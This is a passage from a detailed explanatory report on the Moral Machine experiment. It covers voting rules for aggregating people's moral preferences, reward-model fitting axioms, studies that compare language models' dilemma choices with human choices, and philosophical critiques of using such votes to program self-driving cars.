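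The assumption about difference vectors matters too, because most Moral Machine dilemmas isolate a single contrast, which concentrates their difference vectors in a few directions. Members of real groups also disagree with each other. Feffer and colleagues chose uniform groups for simplicity and expect the problem to persist in mixed ones, but they do not prove this or measure the angles between real groups of visitors.

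If the individual voter models voted on each dilemma separately, the 70% majority would win every dispute with the 30% minority. Honest averaging therefore lets the minority win more disputes than a majority vote would, but fewer than its proportional share.

### Medians and random voters

One way to prevent manipulation is to replace the average with a median. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of voters' weights for each feature separately. In the three-voter example, with weights of −1, −1 and +3, it gives −1, so the one voter with an extreme weight no longer decides the outcome. No individual can gain by misreporting their weights, although a coordinated group sometimes can.

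Taking the median of each feature's weight protects the electorate from outliers but does nothing for minorities. When 70% of voters share a weight vector, the median for every feature is theirs. The *geometric median*, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, gives the same result here, because each unit moved away from the majority's vector adds 0.7 to the average distance and subtracts at most 0.3. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the coordinate-wise median might be worse than averaging, because the majority always wins even when everyone is honest. They did not try medians on the Moral Machine data.

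*Random dictatorship* picks one voter at random and follows that person's model. A minority of 30% then wins 30% of disputes on average, whatever the angle between its weights and the majority's. Voters can't gain by lying, because a voter's report matters only when it alone decides the outcome. The obvious objections are that a lottery settles a matter of life and death and that only the person drawn has a say.

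*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines this rule in more detail and tests it on Moral Machine respondents. It measures a person's welfare by comparing a system's decisions with coin tosses:

welfare = average over dilemmas of (her utility for *x* − her utility for *z*) × (P(system chooses *x*) − ½).

A positive number means the system serves her better than a coin flip would, and a negative number means it serves her worse. Choosing by the average weight vector maximises total welfare, assuming different people's fitted utilities can be added together.

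The study proves that voters have no reason to lie if each dilemma gets a separate vote and an extra vote for one side never reduces that side's chances. Each vote records only which side a person prefers, so exaggerating achieves nothing. Drawing a random voter for each dilemma meets both conditions, but so does majority rule, so a rule that gives voters no reason to lie need not protect minorities.

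A single weight vector with logistic choice probabilities can give each person the same average welfare as the random-dictatorship lottery, without storing everyone's model. The match is exact in most cases and as close as one likes in the rest, but it doesn't extend to the lottery's probabilities in each dilemma.

In theory, the welfare loss from random dictatorship has no limit, because a randomly chosen voter will usually share the mild preference of a large majority even when a few people strongly prefer the opposite. On the Moral Machine data, the rule lost 41.8% of the maximum total welfare, compared with 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for responses by language models and 31.0% for food donations. The study's main text calls the losses limited, which describes the kidney result better than the Moral Machine one. However, the models behind the 41.8% figure predicted only about 60%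 of held-out choices. Random errors in the estimated weights make people look more divided than they are, so the true loss is probably smaller.

The study also proposes a *harm floor*. The system maximises total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a chosen level, such as zero. This is mathematically the same as averaging with extra influence for the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In a test on 2,387 people who had rated language models' responses, the floor removed the harm that some of them suffered under ordinary averaging. It also lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a few people's views made everyone else much worse off.

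A welfare floor for every individual requires accurate models of every individual, which can't be built from the Moral Machine data. The researchers randomly split everyone's answers in half and used each half to estimate how much each respondent's participation affects the welfare of each of the others. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.08, so a floor based on such models might well protect the wrong people. The results about honest voting also don't cover such a floor, so people might gain by claiming to be worse off than they are.

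### Taking turns over many decisions

A car company would face many dilemmas, so a minority could win some of them without a lottery. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* studies voting rules that take into account which voters got what they wanted in earlier rounds. In each round, voters approve one or more alternatives. A group with 30% of the voters that agrees in every round should get at least 30% of the decisions, rounded down. If it agrees in only half of the rounds, it should get at least 15%.

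A group's entitlement to a share of decisions can be defined in a weaker or a stronger way. The weaker version counts a decision toward the group's share if any member approves it. Suppose that two of four voters always approve *a*, while one of them also always approves *b* and the other *c*. Over eight rounds, the pair is entitled to four decisions, and a rule can satisfy the weaker version by choosing *b* twice and *c* twice. Each then approves only two decisions, although both would have approved four if the rule had chosen *a* four times. The stronger version requires at least one member to approve at least four of the decisions.

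The simplest of the three rules in the study is *Sequential Phragmén*, based on a nineteenth-century voting method. Each decision creates a load of 1, which is shared among the voters who approve it. The rule picks the alternative that minimizes the highest total load among its supporters. If 70 voters always want one thing and 30 always want the other, each decision for the majority adds 1/70 to the load of each of its members, and each decision for the minority adds 1/30. The majority wins the first two rounds. A third win would bring its members' loads to 3/70 each, which is more than 1/30, so the minority wins the third round. After ten rounds, the majority has won seven and the minority three.

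Sequential Phragmén satisfies the weaker guarantee and needs no information about future decisions. The Method of Equal Shares gives a stronger guarantee to groups that always agree, but it only works if the total number of decisions is known in advance. Proportional Approval Voting satisfies the strongest guarantee, but it needs all the votes in advance, which is impossible for a car that encounters dilemmas one at a time.

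The researchers tested the rules using one model per country as the voters, and compared the results with those of a single global model trained on an equal number of responses from each country. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly, unless the countries already had very similar preferences. But a group that is a minority in every country has no voter of its own, so the test provides little evidence about minorities within countries.

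Taking turns is also harder to defend for crashes than for decisions such as hiring. Two identical crashes could end differently because one group was due a win, which would be difficult to explain to the victims' families. The rules also count every approved decision equally, so a minority might win the disputes it cares about least.

### A veto for minorities

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* instead rules out options that society should not accept. Each option is a whole policy for a car, described by a weight vector. Each voter ranks the policies and says which ones are acceptable. The output is the set of policies that pass, which may contain many, in which case somebody still has to choose among them, or sometimes none.

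The basic rule lets a group of *s* voters out of *n* block a policy if every member finds it unacceptable and prefers more than a share 1 − s/n of the other policies to it. A united minority of 30% can therefore block roughly the 30% of policies it likes least, whatever everyone else prefers.

This rule can let through a policy that hardly anyone approves if the policy's opponents don't agree on better ones. The researchers therefore prefer a version that divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who approve the policy. A minority of 10% can then block about 11% of policies, and one of 30% can block about 43%. Any policy that passes has the approval of at least half of the voters.

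In the Moral Machine test, the researchers used models of 137 countries to evaluate 100 random policies in each of 60 set-ups. Visitors to the site never approved or rejected policies, so the researchers inferred approval from the fitted weights, for example by assuming that each country accepts its top 20%, 30% or 40%. The basic rule let through at least one policy without majority approval in every set-up, while the preferred version never did, as its proof guarantees.

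The Moral Machine test is a weak test of minority protection because the countries' models agree too much. In every set-up, all 137 countries approved at least one of the policies. Accepting every policy with majority approval never let through a policy that a minority could have blocked under the basic rule. On kidney survey data from 301 individuals, majority approval let through such a policy in 37 of 60 set-ups. Repeating the Moral Machine test with individuals, or with groups within each country, would be more informative. The study also assumes that voters are truthful.

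### Ten disputes under each rule

A small example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose 70 people care only about saving lives and give each life a weight of 1. The other 30 care only about the law and give a weight of −1 to each person spared who was crossing illegally. The two weight vectors are 90° apart. In every dilemma, a larger group is crossing illegally and a smaller group is crossing legally, with one to five people in each, which gives ten possible combinations of group sizes. The 70 always want to save the larger group, and the 30 the smaller one.

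The average weights are 0.7 for each life and −0.3 for each offender. Saving *m* offenders therefore has a utility of 0.4*m*, and saving *k* law-abiding people has a utility of 0.7*k*, so the larger group, the offenders, survives if it is more than 1.75 times the size of the other. The minority wins four of the ten disputes: three against two, four against three, five against three, and five against four. That is more than the 26% predicted for groups 90° apart, because the ten dilemmas aren't spread evenly across all directions. The result also depends on how illegal crossing is encoded. If it counted once for the whole group instead of once per person, the minority would win none.

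The table adds up each group's welfare over the ten dilemmas, again compared with coin tosses. The majority's welfare is measured in lives and the minority's in offenders, so the two columns use different units.

| Rule | Disputes the minority wins | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or median | 0 | +10 | −20 |
| Average weights | 4 | +5 | −3 |
| Random voter for each dilemma | 3 on average | +4 | −8 |
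| Sequential Phragmén | 3 | 0 to +7 | −12 to −5 |
| Average with a harm floor of zero | 4.75 on average | +3.5 | 0 |

Drawing a random voter for each dilemma leaves both groups worse off than averaging. It gives the minority a fair number of wins but ignores how much is at stake in each dispute. Averaging lets the minority win where saving the larger group means sparing many offenders for only one or two extra lives. Sequential Phragmén ignores the stakes too, so its results depend on the order in which the dilemmas arrive. The harm floor gives up some of the majority's gains so that the minority does no worse than with coin tosses. It can do this by letting the minority win the same four disputes as under averaging, and usually also the one between four offenders and two law-abiding people.

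Averaging has this advantage only if people are honest. Suppose the majority claimed to like offenders, reporting weights of 0.90 for each life and +0.43 for each offender. The average would be 0.63 for each life and zero for each offender, and the majority would win all ten disputes. The majority could gain nothing by lying if the rule were a majority vote or a random draw.

A veto can't help the minority in a dilemma with two options, because 30% of the voters can block only the worst 30% of options. It can help when people judge whole policies. For example, suppose there are ten disputes and eleven policies, which let the minority win anywhere from none to all ten. The majority accepts policies that give the minority up to four disputes, and the minority accepts those that give it at least five. The basic rule leaves the policies that give the minority three or four disputes, while the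 version that takes approval into account leaves only the policy that gives it four.

### Fitting one model to everyone's answers

Most of these rules start with a separate model for each voter. Many researchers instead fit one model to a whole population's answers, as Baharav and colleagues do for each country. A model fitted to pooled answers may rank *b* above *a* even when every voter's weights rank *a* above *b*, an error that averaging the voters' weights can't produce.

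Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for the reward models that companies use to train language models, which work much like the models in this report's earlier sections. Their voters each have a weight vector and rank a fixed list of alternatives accordingly. A procedure then finds the single weight vector that minimises the total penalty for disagreeing with the voters. The researchers test it against two requirements:

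- *Pareto optimality*: if every voter prefers *a* to *b*, the fitted model must too.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking that some weight vector can produce, the fitted model must produce that ranking.

Under mild conditions, every procedure with a convex penalty violates both requirements for some set of voters and alternatives. These procedures include maximum likelihood estimation for the logistic and Thurstone-Mosteller models, whose log-likelihoods are concave. The proof does not show how common the violations are.

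*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the cause with a one-voter example. The voter gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and the alternatives are *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 0) and *c* = (−0.1, 0.1). Their utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*. A logistic model is then fitted to her three comparisons, with the weight vector constrained to length 1. Two of the comparisons involve *a* and a large difference in the first feature, while *b* and *c* are almost identical. The model therefore fits best with nearly all the weight on the first feature, at roughly 1.00 and 0.06. These weights give *c* a utility of −0.09 and *b* a utility of 0, so the model ranks *b* above *c*, although she ranked *c* above *b*.

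Large differences use up most of the allowed length. When there are several voters, their disagreements keep the weights from growing, so no explicit limit is needed. The usual penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that meets both requirements. It scores the alternatives by Copeland's rule, then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it chooses the highest-scoring alternative that some weight vector can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule protects unanimous voters and majorities but not minorities, so the majority would win all ten of the disputes above.

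Two papers from late 2026 examine how to avoid the violations. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) let each alternative's score deviate a little from the weighted sum and find the smallest total deviation that satisfies the requirements. The deviations apply only to alternatives that people have already judged, so in a second version they add the goal of making the weighted sum itself right as often as possible. They also point out an incorrect weight vector in the original proof, but it is easy to correct and the theorem stands.

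They tested this on rankings of statements from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. Each of 500 questions had four statements ranked by five people. The usual logistic fit reversed 17.5% of the unanimous and majority preferences, and their method reversed 1.4%. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 2.2% and 0.4%. So violations happen with real data, but they mostly affect majority preferences and only occasionally unanimous ones. They counted errors on the same rankings they used for fitting, and their model had 768 features, which makes it much easier to fit many preferences at once than it would be with the Moral Machine's 23.

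Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks, can still contradict preferences that everyone shares. Changing the questions works better. If the differences between the options are all the same size and point equally often in every direction, a linear model respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, although it can still go against a majority. The Moral Machine's single-contrast dilemmas are far from meeting these conditions.

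## Using the human choices to test and train other AI systems

Researchers now use the Moral Machine data mainly to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model the same kind of dilemma that visitors to the site saw and measure how closely its choices match the visitors' choices. Most of these tests follow a procedure from *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023).

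### From a dilemma to a distance

A program generates dilemmas using the website's rules and writes each one as text. "Case 1" might describe the car continuing ahead and "Case 2" the car swerving into a concrete barrier, each with a list of who dies and who is spared. The model has to choose which case is better for autonomous driving.

Takemoto put 50,000 such dilemmas to each of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4, which cost more to run. He discarded every answer that didn't clearly pick a case, then computed the same nine AMCEs that Awad and colleagues had computed for people. If m₁ to m₉ are the model's AMCEs and h₁ to h₉ the human ones, the distance between them is

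D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²).

A distance of zero means that the model has the same average preferences as the website's visitors. Other values are harder to interpret. Take only age and social status, where the human AMCEs are 0.49 and 0.35, and compare three imaginary models:

| | Age | Social status | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.49 | 0 | 0.35 |
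| Model B | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model C | 0.28 | 0.07 | √(0.21² + 0.28²) = 0.35 |

Status does not affect Model A's choices. Model B saves the younger group 92% of the time, far more often than people do. Model C's choices show both human preferences, but only weakly. The distance is the same for all three, so the separate AMCEs are needed to see how each model differs from people.

A model that chose at random in every dilemma would have nine AMCEs of zero and a distance of about 1.1 from the human values. A model with a larger distance matches human preferences less closely than random choice does.

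### Fifty-two models

The largest published comparison of this kind in 2025 came from bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They tested 52 models, mostly on 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas each. The coin toss in this selection of their results is added for comparison:

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, versions from March 2023 to April 2024 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
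| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 with 70 billion parameters | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| GPT-4o and o1 (but o1-mini: 0.7) | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| *A coin toss* | *about 1.1* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters | 1.2 and 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters | about 2.0 |

Among models with published weights, larger ones tended to make choices closer to people's (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), but there were many exceptions. For example, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was closer than the 3-billion one. Newer versions were often no closer than older ones, and the distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

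Many of the larger models show the main human preferences much more strongly than people do. GPT-4 saved humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones almost every time, with AMCEs above 0.9. Its AMCE for gender was 0.4, so it saved women about 70% of the time. Some models reversed a human preference. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus tended to save people of lower status (−0.3) and less fit people (about −0.5).

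A reversed preference of this kind clearly departs from visitors' choices, but a model that matches those choices more closely isn't necessarily better. On the sliders that visitors could set after the game, the most common position was neutral on five of the nine factors, including status and gender. A model that was neutral on those five and matched people's choices on the other four would have a distance of 0.42. If it also ignored age, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, the distance would be 0.65, slightly further from people's choices than the best version of GPT-4, which strongly favours women. Being neutral about status therefore counts against a model on this measure, even though many visitors held that view themselves.

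### Larger models and longer reasoning

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Some were the same model with its extended reasoning switched on or off. Distance fell with size S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A tenfold increase in model size multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10) = 0.79, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. On the fitted line, the distance from people is about 1.4 for a model with a billion parameters, 1.1 for one with ten billion (about the same as for a coin toss), and 0.7 for one with a trillion.

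Size explained half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50), and release date explained almost none once size was controlled for. But nearly all the models came out in 2024 and 2025, so a trend over time would be hard to detect. The sizes of the proprietary models are also outside estimates, because their makers don't publish them.

Models that reason at length before answering matched human choices more closely than other models did, especially at small sizes. The fitted coefficients imply that their distance from human choices was about 30% smaller at one billion parameters, 20% smaller at ten billion and 9% smaller at a hundred billion.

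Takemoto suggests that human-like moral judgment emerges with scale. Another possible explanation is that models remember published findings about human choices, which larger models would presumably do better. The 2018 study was widely reported, and a model that has learned that people spare the young and the law-abiding could apply this to any new case. Takemoto argues that models can't have memorised the test because a program generates the dilemmas from a practically endless supply, but this doesn't rule out memory of the findings. Testing models on unpublished human preferences would help to separate the two explanations.

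### Case 1 or (A)

Small models may also be bad at the task for reasons unrelated to morality. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran the 2023 test on Llama 2 and got nearly identical results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

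A model that always picks the same label should have no preferences, but it can appear to have them here because the program that generated the dilemmas did not spread the groups evenly over the two labels. In the dilemmas about group size, choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group 6,256 times out of 8,342. A model that answered "Case 1" every time would therefore have an AMCE of 0.50 for saving more lives, close to the human value of 0.51.

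This flaw may explain an odd result in the 2023 study. PaLM 2 tended to save smaller groups, people of lower status, less fit people and women, and to save humans over pets. A model that often answered "Case 2" regardless of the content would show the same five preferences. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 for its reasons, it often said that its choice would kill fewer people, even when both groups were the same size or its choice killed more. Oh and Demberg did not test PaLM 2, so this explanation remains a guess.

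They corrected the program and tested seven models again, adding a large Llama model. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still had clear preferences on several factors, though these often differed from the ones in the original study. The two versions of OLMo, a small open model, had almost no preference on most factors.

Next they asked four of the models the same questions in 16 formats, with changes as small as a different separator between the instructions and the dilemma. The large Llama model gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of dilemmas, and the other three did so for 1.3% or less. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in such dilemmas.

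That may be too strong, because 16 identical answers in a row is a demanding standard. Participants in the kidney studies departed from their usual answer 14% of the time on some controversial questions, and someone who did that would give her usual answer 16 times in a row only 9% of the time (0.86¹⁶). The differences between factors are better evidence. In dilemmas that differed in only one of the six main factors, rewording changed the large Llama model's answers 16% of the time for humans against pets and 22% for group size, but 59% for age and 70% for gender. Its preferences for humans and for larger groups are therefore fairly solid, but its AMCE for gender could be due to the particular wording used.

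The same model was right 99% of the time when one case killed people and the other killed nobody, compared with about 90% for the small Llama 2. Part of the improvement with size may therefore come from larger models following the question more reliably. According to their papers, the later comparisons generate dilemmas by the 2023 method. If their labels were uneven too, a model's tendency to choose "Case 1" could explain some of their stranger findings, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash changing from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7) between two versions.

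Refusals distort the results in a different way. In the 2023 study, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave a valid answer about 80% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version almost never did, so Takemoto left it out. Oh and Demberg report that the larger version usually replied that it could not choose between the two cases. They consider this the ideal response from a model that can't weigh the cases reliably.

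Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 dilemmas about status, saves the higher-status group in 15 and saves the lower-status group in 5. Its AMCE over the 20 valid answers is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, a stronger preference for status than people have. Counting each refusal as equal treatment would give 0.10. Papers that publish a distance should therefore also report the share of dilemmas the model answered, preferably for each factor.

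### Other languages and other countries

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) avoided refusals by writing the start of the model's answer themselves, up to the words "it should save". They presented the two groups in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second option. Their 460 dilemmas cover six of the nine factors, leaving out legality, swerving and passengers. Translating the dilemmas into 107 languages with Google Translate and asking each one in both orders gave 98,440 questions.

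The researchers gave these dilemmas to 19 models and compared the answers in each language with the choices of people in the countries where it is spoken. Very few models matched human preferences well overall. Agreement varied between languages, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it was worse for languages with few speakers or little text online. They describe the human choices as a record of what people did, not a guide to what a system should do. Like the website, though, their test does not offer equal treatment as an option.

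All of these tests ask a model what the car should do. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, ask instead what people would say. The Moral Machine is one of 20 datasets in their benchmark, and the task is to predict how a country's respondents divided between the two options. If P is the real division, Q the prediction and U an even split, the basic score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q)/TVD(P, U)),

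where TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose that 80% of a country's respondents would save the child. A model that predicts 65% is off by 0.15, while an even split is off by 0.30, so the model scores 50. (The published scores divide by the average for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

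The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across the benchmark, and ten models did worse than always predicting an even split. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning didn't help, though it did in Takemoto's test. Scores also correlated strongly with those on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94), as one would expect if predicting people depends partly on knowing about them.

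Testing how well a model predicts people's choices is arguably a fairer use of the data than the distance tests. A model can score well by predicting that people in some country favour high-status characters, even if its own choices don't favour them. To score well on the distance tests, it would have to copy the preference.

### Newer models and the trouble with averages

Most tests of more recent models no longer use self-driving car dilemmas. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all rated it permissible to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, with the highest possible confidence. Their answers agree with the human preference for saving more lives, but the number of lives is the easiest factor to match.

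Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of wrongs, such as a cruel act and a disloyal one, and asked which was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of pairs, with two orders at each of six levels of severity. The researchers checked whether the answers in each set fitted any ranking. If a model picks A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A, no weights can reproduce its choices.

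In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's more likely answer on every pair. In only eight of those sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, the model gave that answer a probability of at least 90% on every pair. Presenting the same pairs in the opposite order changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Averaging each model's 12 sets hid nearly all of this. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same and resembled the typical human one. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. The models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have made them more consistent.

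An AMCE is also an average over thousands of dilemmas, so a model could have nine human-like AMCEs and still change its choices whenever someone reordered the options. A small distance between the model's AMCEs and the human ones is evidence that its average choices resemble those of one self-selected group of people on one task. Researchers would have to compare choices on individual dilemmas, in several wordings, to show that the model would also treat a particular dilemma as people do.

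### Training on moral preferences

Researchers have also tried to give AI systems moral preferences and then test the systems on car dilemmas. Goel and colleagues trained a small transformer directly on the Moral Machine choices. Two projects from 2026 used preferences from other sources.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of GPT-4o using economic theory, with no moral judgments supplied by people. They wrote utility functions for two kinds of agent. *Homo economicus* cares only about its own payoff, while *homo moralis* also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The researchers worked out the best moves for each agent in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.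 They then trained the models on these solutions and the reasoning behind them.

Both copies' answers then favoured saving more lives in the car dilemmas. They differed when the researchers asked about buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people, much like the question in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys. The self-interested copy's answers showed less willingness to buy when family members would be on board, while the moral copy's stayed the same whoever was in the car. Ordinary GPT-4o's answers consistently put others first. Training on abstract games can therefore change a model's answers about cars, but the study used only written questions, with no vehicle or driving simulator.

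In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed a component that would take over from a car's normal software when braking can no longer prevent a crash. It chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. Two college students compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. A logistic choice model turned their answers into a reward, which made up 70% of the signal used to train the component.

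The researchers used 200 invented scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and counted a decision as correct if it killed the fewest pedestrians. The component was correct in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%) with the students' feedback, and 90.3% of the time without it. No whole number of scenarios out of 40 gives 90.3%, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the students rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the component learned this accurately.

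The students may well have had such preferences, but the results also suggest a simpler failure. The component trained on their feedback swerved right but never left, which neither self-sacrifice nor a dislike of intervening explains. Swerving left was correct in half of all scenarios, so always doing it would have been better than 42.5%. The researchers report that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the feedback, which is easy to believe with only two raters.

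The component receives each scenario as a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction, and makes a single choice. It has never controlled a car, even a simulated one. The numbers follow the format of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, but the paper uses CARLA itself only for an illustration.

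## Deciding whether dilemma choices should guide real vehicles

A model that predicts visitors' choices well could still be a bad guide for a car. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that Edmond Awad described the Moral Machine's purpose as purely descriptive, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system uses the same choices to automate decisions. The difference matters because an objection to using the votes to control a car may not apply to showing them to a legislator.

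### What popular agreement can justify

In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) attacks the whole project. He reconstructs the case for it in four steps. First, researchers find out what the public would prefer. Second, they use this to claim popular acceptance and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that citizens' agreement gives moral licence. Fourth, they treat this licence as permission to program cars that spare or condemn people outside them. Harris thinks all four steps fail.

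The weakest step seems to be the inference that a choice is justified because the public accepts it. In a passage quoted by Paulo and colleagues, Harris compares this to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He also objects that public morality develops slowly, through history, literature and personal experience, while visitors to the site choose within seconds and know almost nothing about the case.

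In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne calls the approach incompatible with moral investigation. Etienne also sees a great danger to democracies in theories of computational social choice, the field that studies voting rules like those in the preceding sections. According to LaCroix, Etienne objects that the researchers rely on social acceptability instead of fairness or rightness, and that individual opinions about such dilemmas may be highly volatile.

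The Moral Machine's creators agree that policy experts should settle the rules, and say they never wanted a referendum. But they think experts do this better when they know what citizens prefer. Public opinion might break the tie when experts can't agree, and experts who reject a popular preference will know that they have to explain why. The creators give the example of Germany, where the government's expert commission prohibited any distinction by age, although most visitors to the site spared children at the expense of the elderly. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the creators, has complained that German citizens had no chance to voice their preferences even where the experts disagreed.

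This is a good answer to Harris as long as the choices remain advice. It is a much weaker defense of the voting system, which uses a computed vote to choose the victim. Ariel Procaccia told The Outline that the promise of his research depends on "whether you believe that democracy is the right way to approach this". But one can believe in democracy and still reject the system, because a session of 13 anonymous clicks lacks the public debate, accountable representatives and constitutional limits on majority power that come with elections.

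Paulo and colleagues defend a larger role for public opinion. They cite the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that a theory of justice must partly match people's everyday beliefs about justice. They also doubt that philosophers have better moral intuitions than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise makes moral judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of questions.

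However, Paulo and colleagues make an exception for votes against an identifiable minority. If 70% of a population is elderly, a vote shouldn't decide whether cars save the elderly or the young. This exception covers much of the Moral Machine, since its questions about age, gender, fitness and social status all compare recognisable groups. Their defence works better for questions such as whether a car should save more lives, where most people don't know in advance which side they would be on.

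There is also a practical argument for listening to the public. People can refuse to use a machine if they dislike the ethics built into it, which *The Moral Psychology of AI* describes as an "ethical opt-out." Even the best moral program would do no good if nobody adopted it. This gives manufacturers a reason to study their customers, but pedestrians can't opt out of other people's cars. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people were more willing to buy a car that protects its passengers whatever the harm to others. A company that followed this preference would shift danger onto people who hadn't bought its cars.

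*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* describes a compromise between polling the public and ignoring it, and applies it to the Moral Machine study. The compromise is based on reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of revising judgments about cases and general principles in light of each other until they fit together. If the public's choices serve as the judgments, a preference for saving more lives could survive, but a preference for killing homeless people probably wouldn't, because it conflicts with the principle that people have equal moral worth. Somebody still has to choose the principles, so the method gives the public's choices less authority but leaves the experts' part just as open to dispute.

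### From one crash to a rule for every car

LaCroix's main complaint is that machine ethicists misunderstand what moral dilemmas are for. Philosophers use them to compare cases. Most people would divert a trolley to save five people even though this would kill one, but would not push somebody in front of it to achieve the same result, and the philosopher looks for the difference that explains these reactions. The resulting explanation is conditional on having those intuitions. Philippa Foot was writing about the ethics of abortion, and she could use a trolley because people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion.

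LaCroix argues that a dilemma has no right answer by design, so using dilemmas to check whether a machine behaves ethically is a category mistake. Such a check measures agreement with the average respondent. He considers the reply that there are no objective moral facts, so agreement with people is the closest anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. He grants this but calls it beside the point, because researchers often present a sociological finding as if it were an ethical one. He also worries that a company could call its car "ethical" because it did well on a standard set of trolley problems.

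LaCroix is right that a model that predicts 77% of people's choices should not be called 77% ethical. But he includes Kim and colleagues among his examples of this practice, and they tested whether their model predicted people's choices, which a record of choices can show. The claim that none of the site's questions has a right answer is also too strong. Hardly anyone doubts that a car should hit a cat rather than a child, and the German experts and the public agree on that point.

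Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A choice that seems acceptable in one crash may have terrible effects when every car makes it. This problem would remain even if every visitor answered wisely.

Her main example is a supermarket car park where all cars favour children over the elderly. Children could run about safely, but cars would swerve towards old people, who would in effect lose access to public space. She applies the same test to rules that sound more reasonable. If cars avoid people in the street by swerving onto the pavement, everyone has a reason to walk in the street. If cars spare only those who cross legally, the rule amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking.

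The point about scale holds even though the car park is an exaggeration. Cars there can drive slowly enough to stop, and the rule would apply only when a crash was unavoidable. Suppose that 1,000 unavoidable crashes a year will each kill either a child or an elderly person. If drivers react more or less at random, about 500 of each die. If every car follows the most common choice on the website, 1,000 elderly people die and no children do. A visitor who clicks on one picture doesn't see this total and may not want it.

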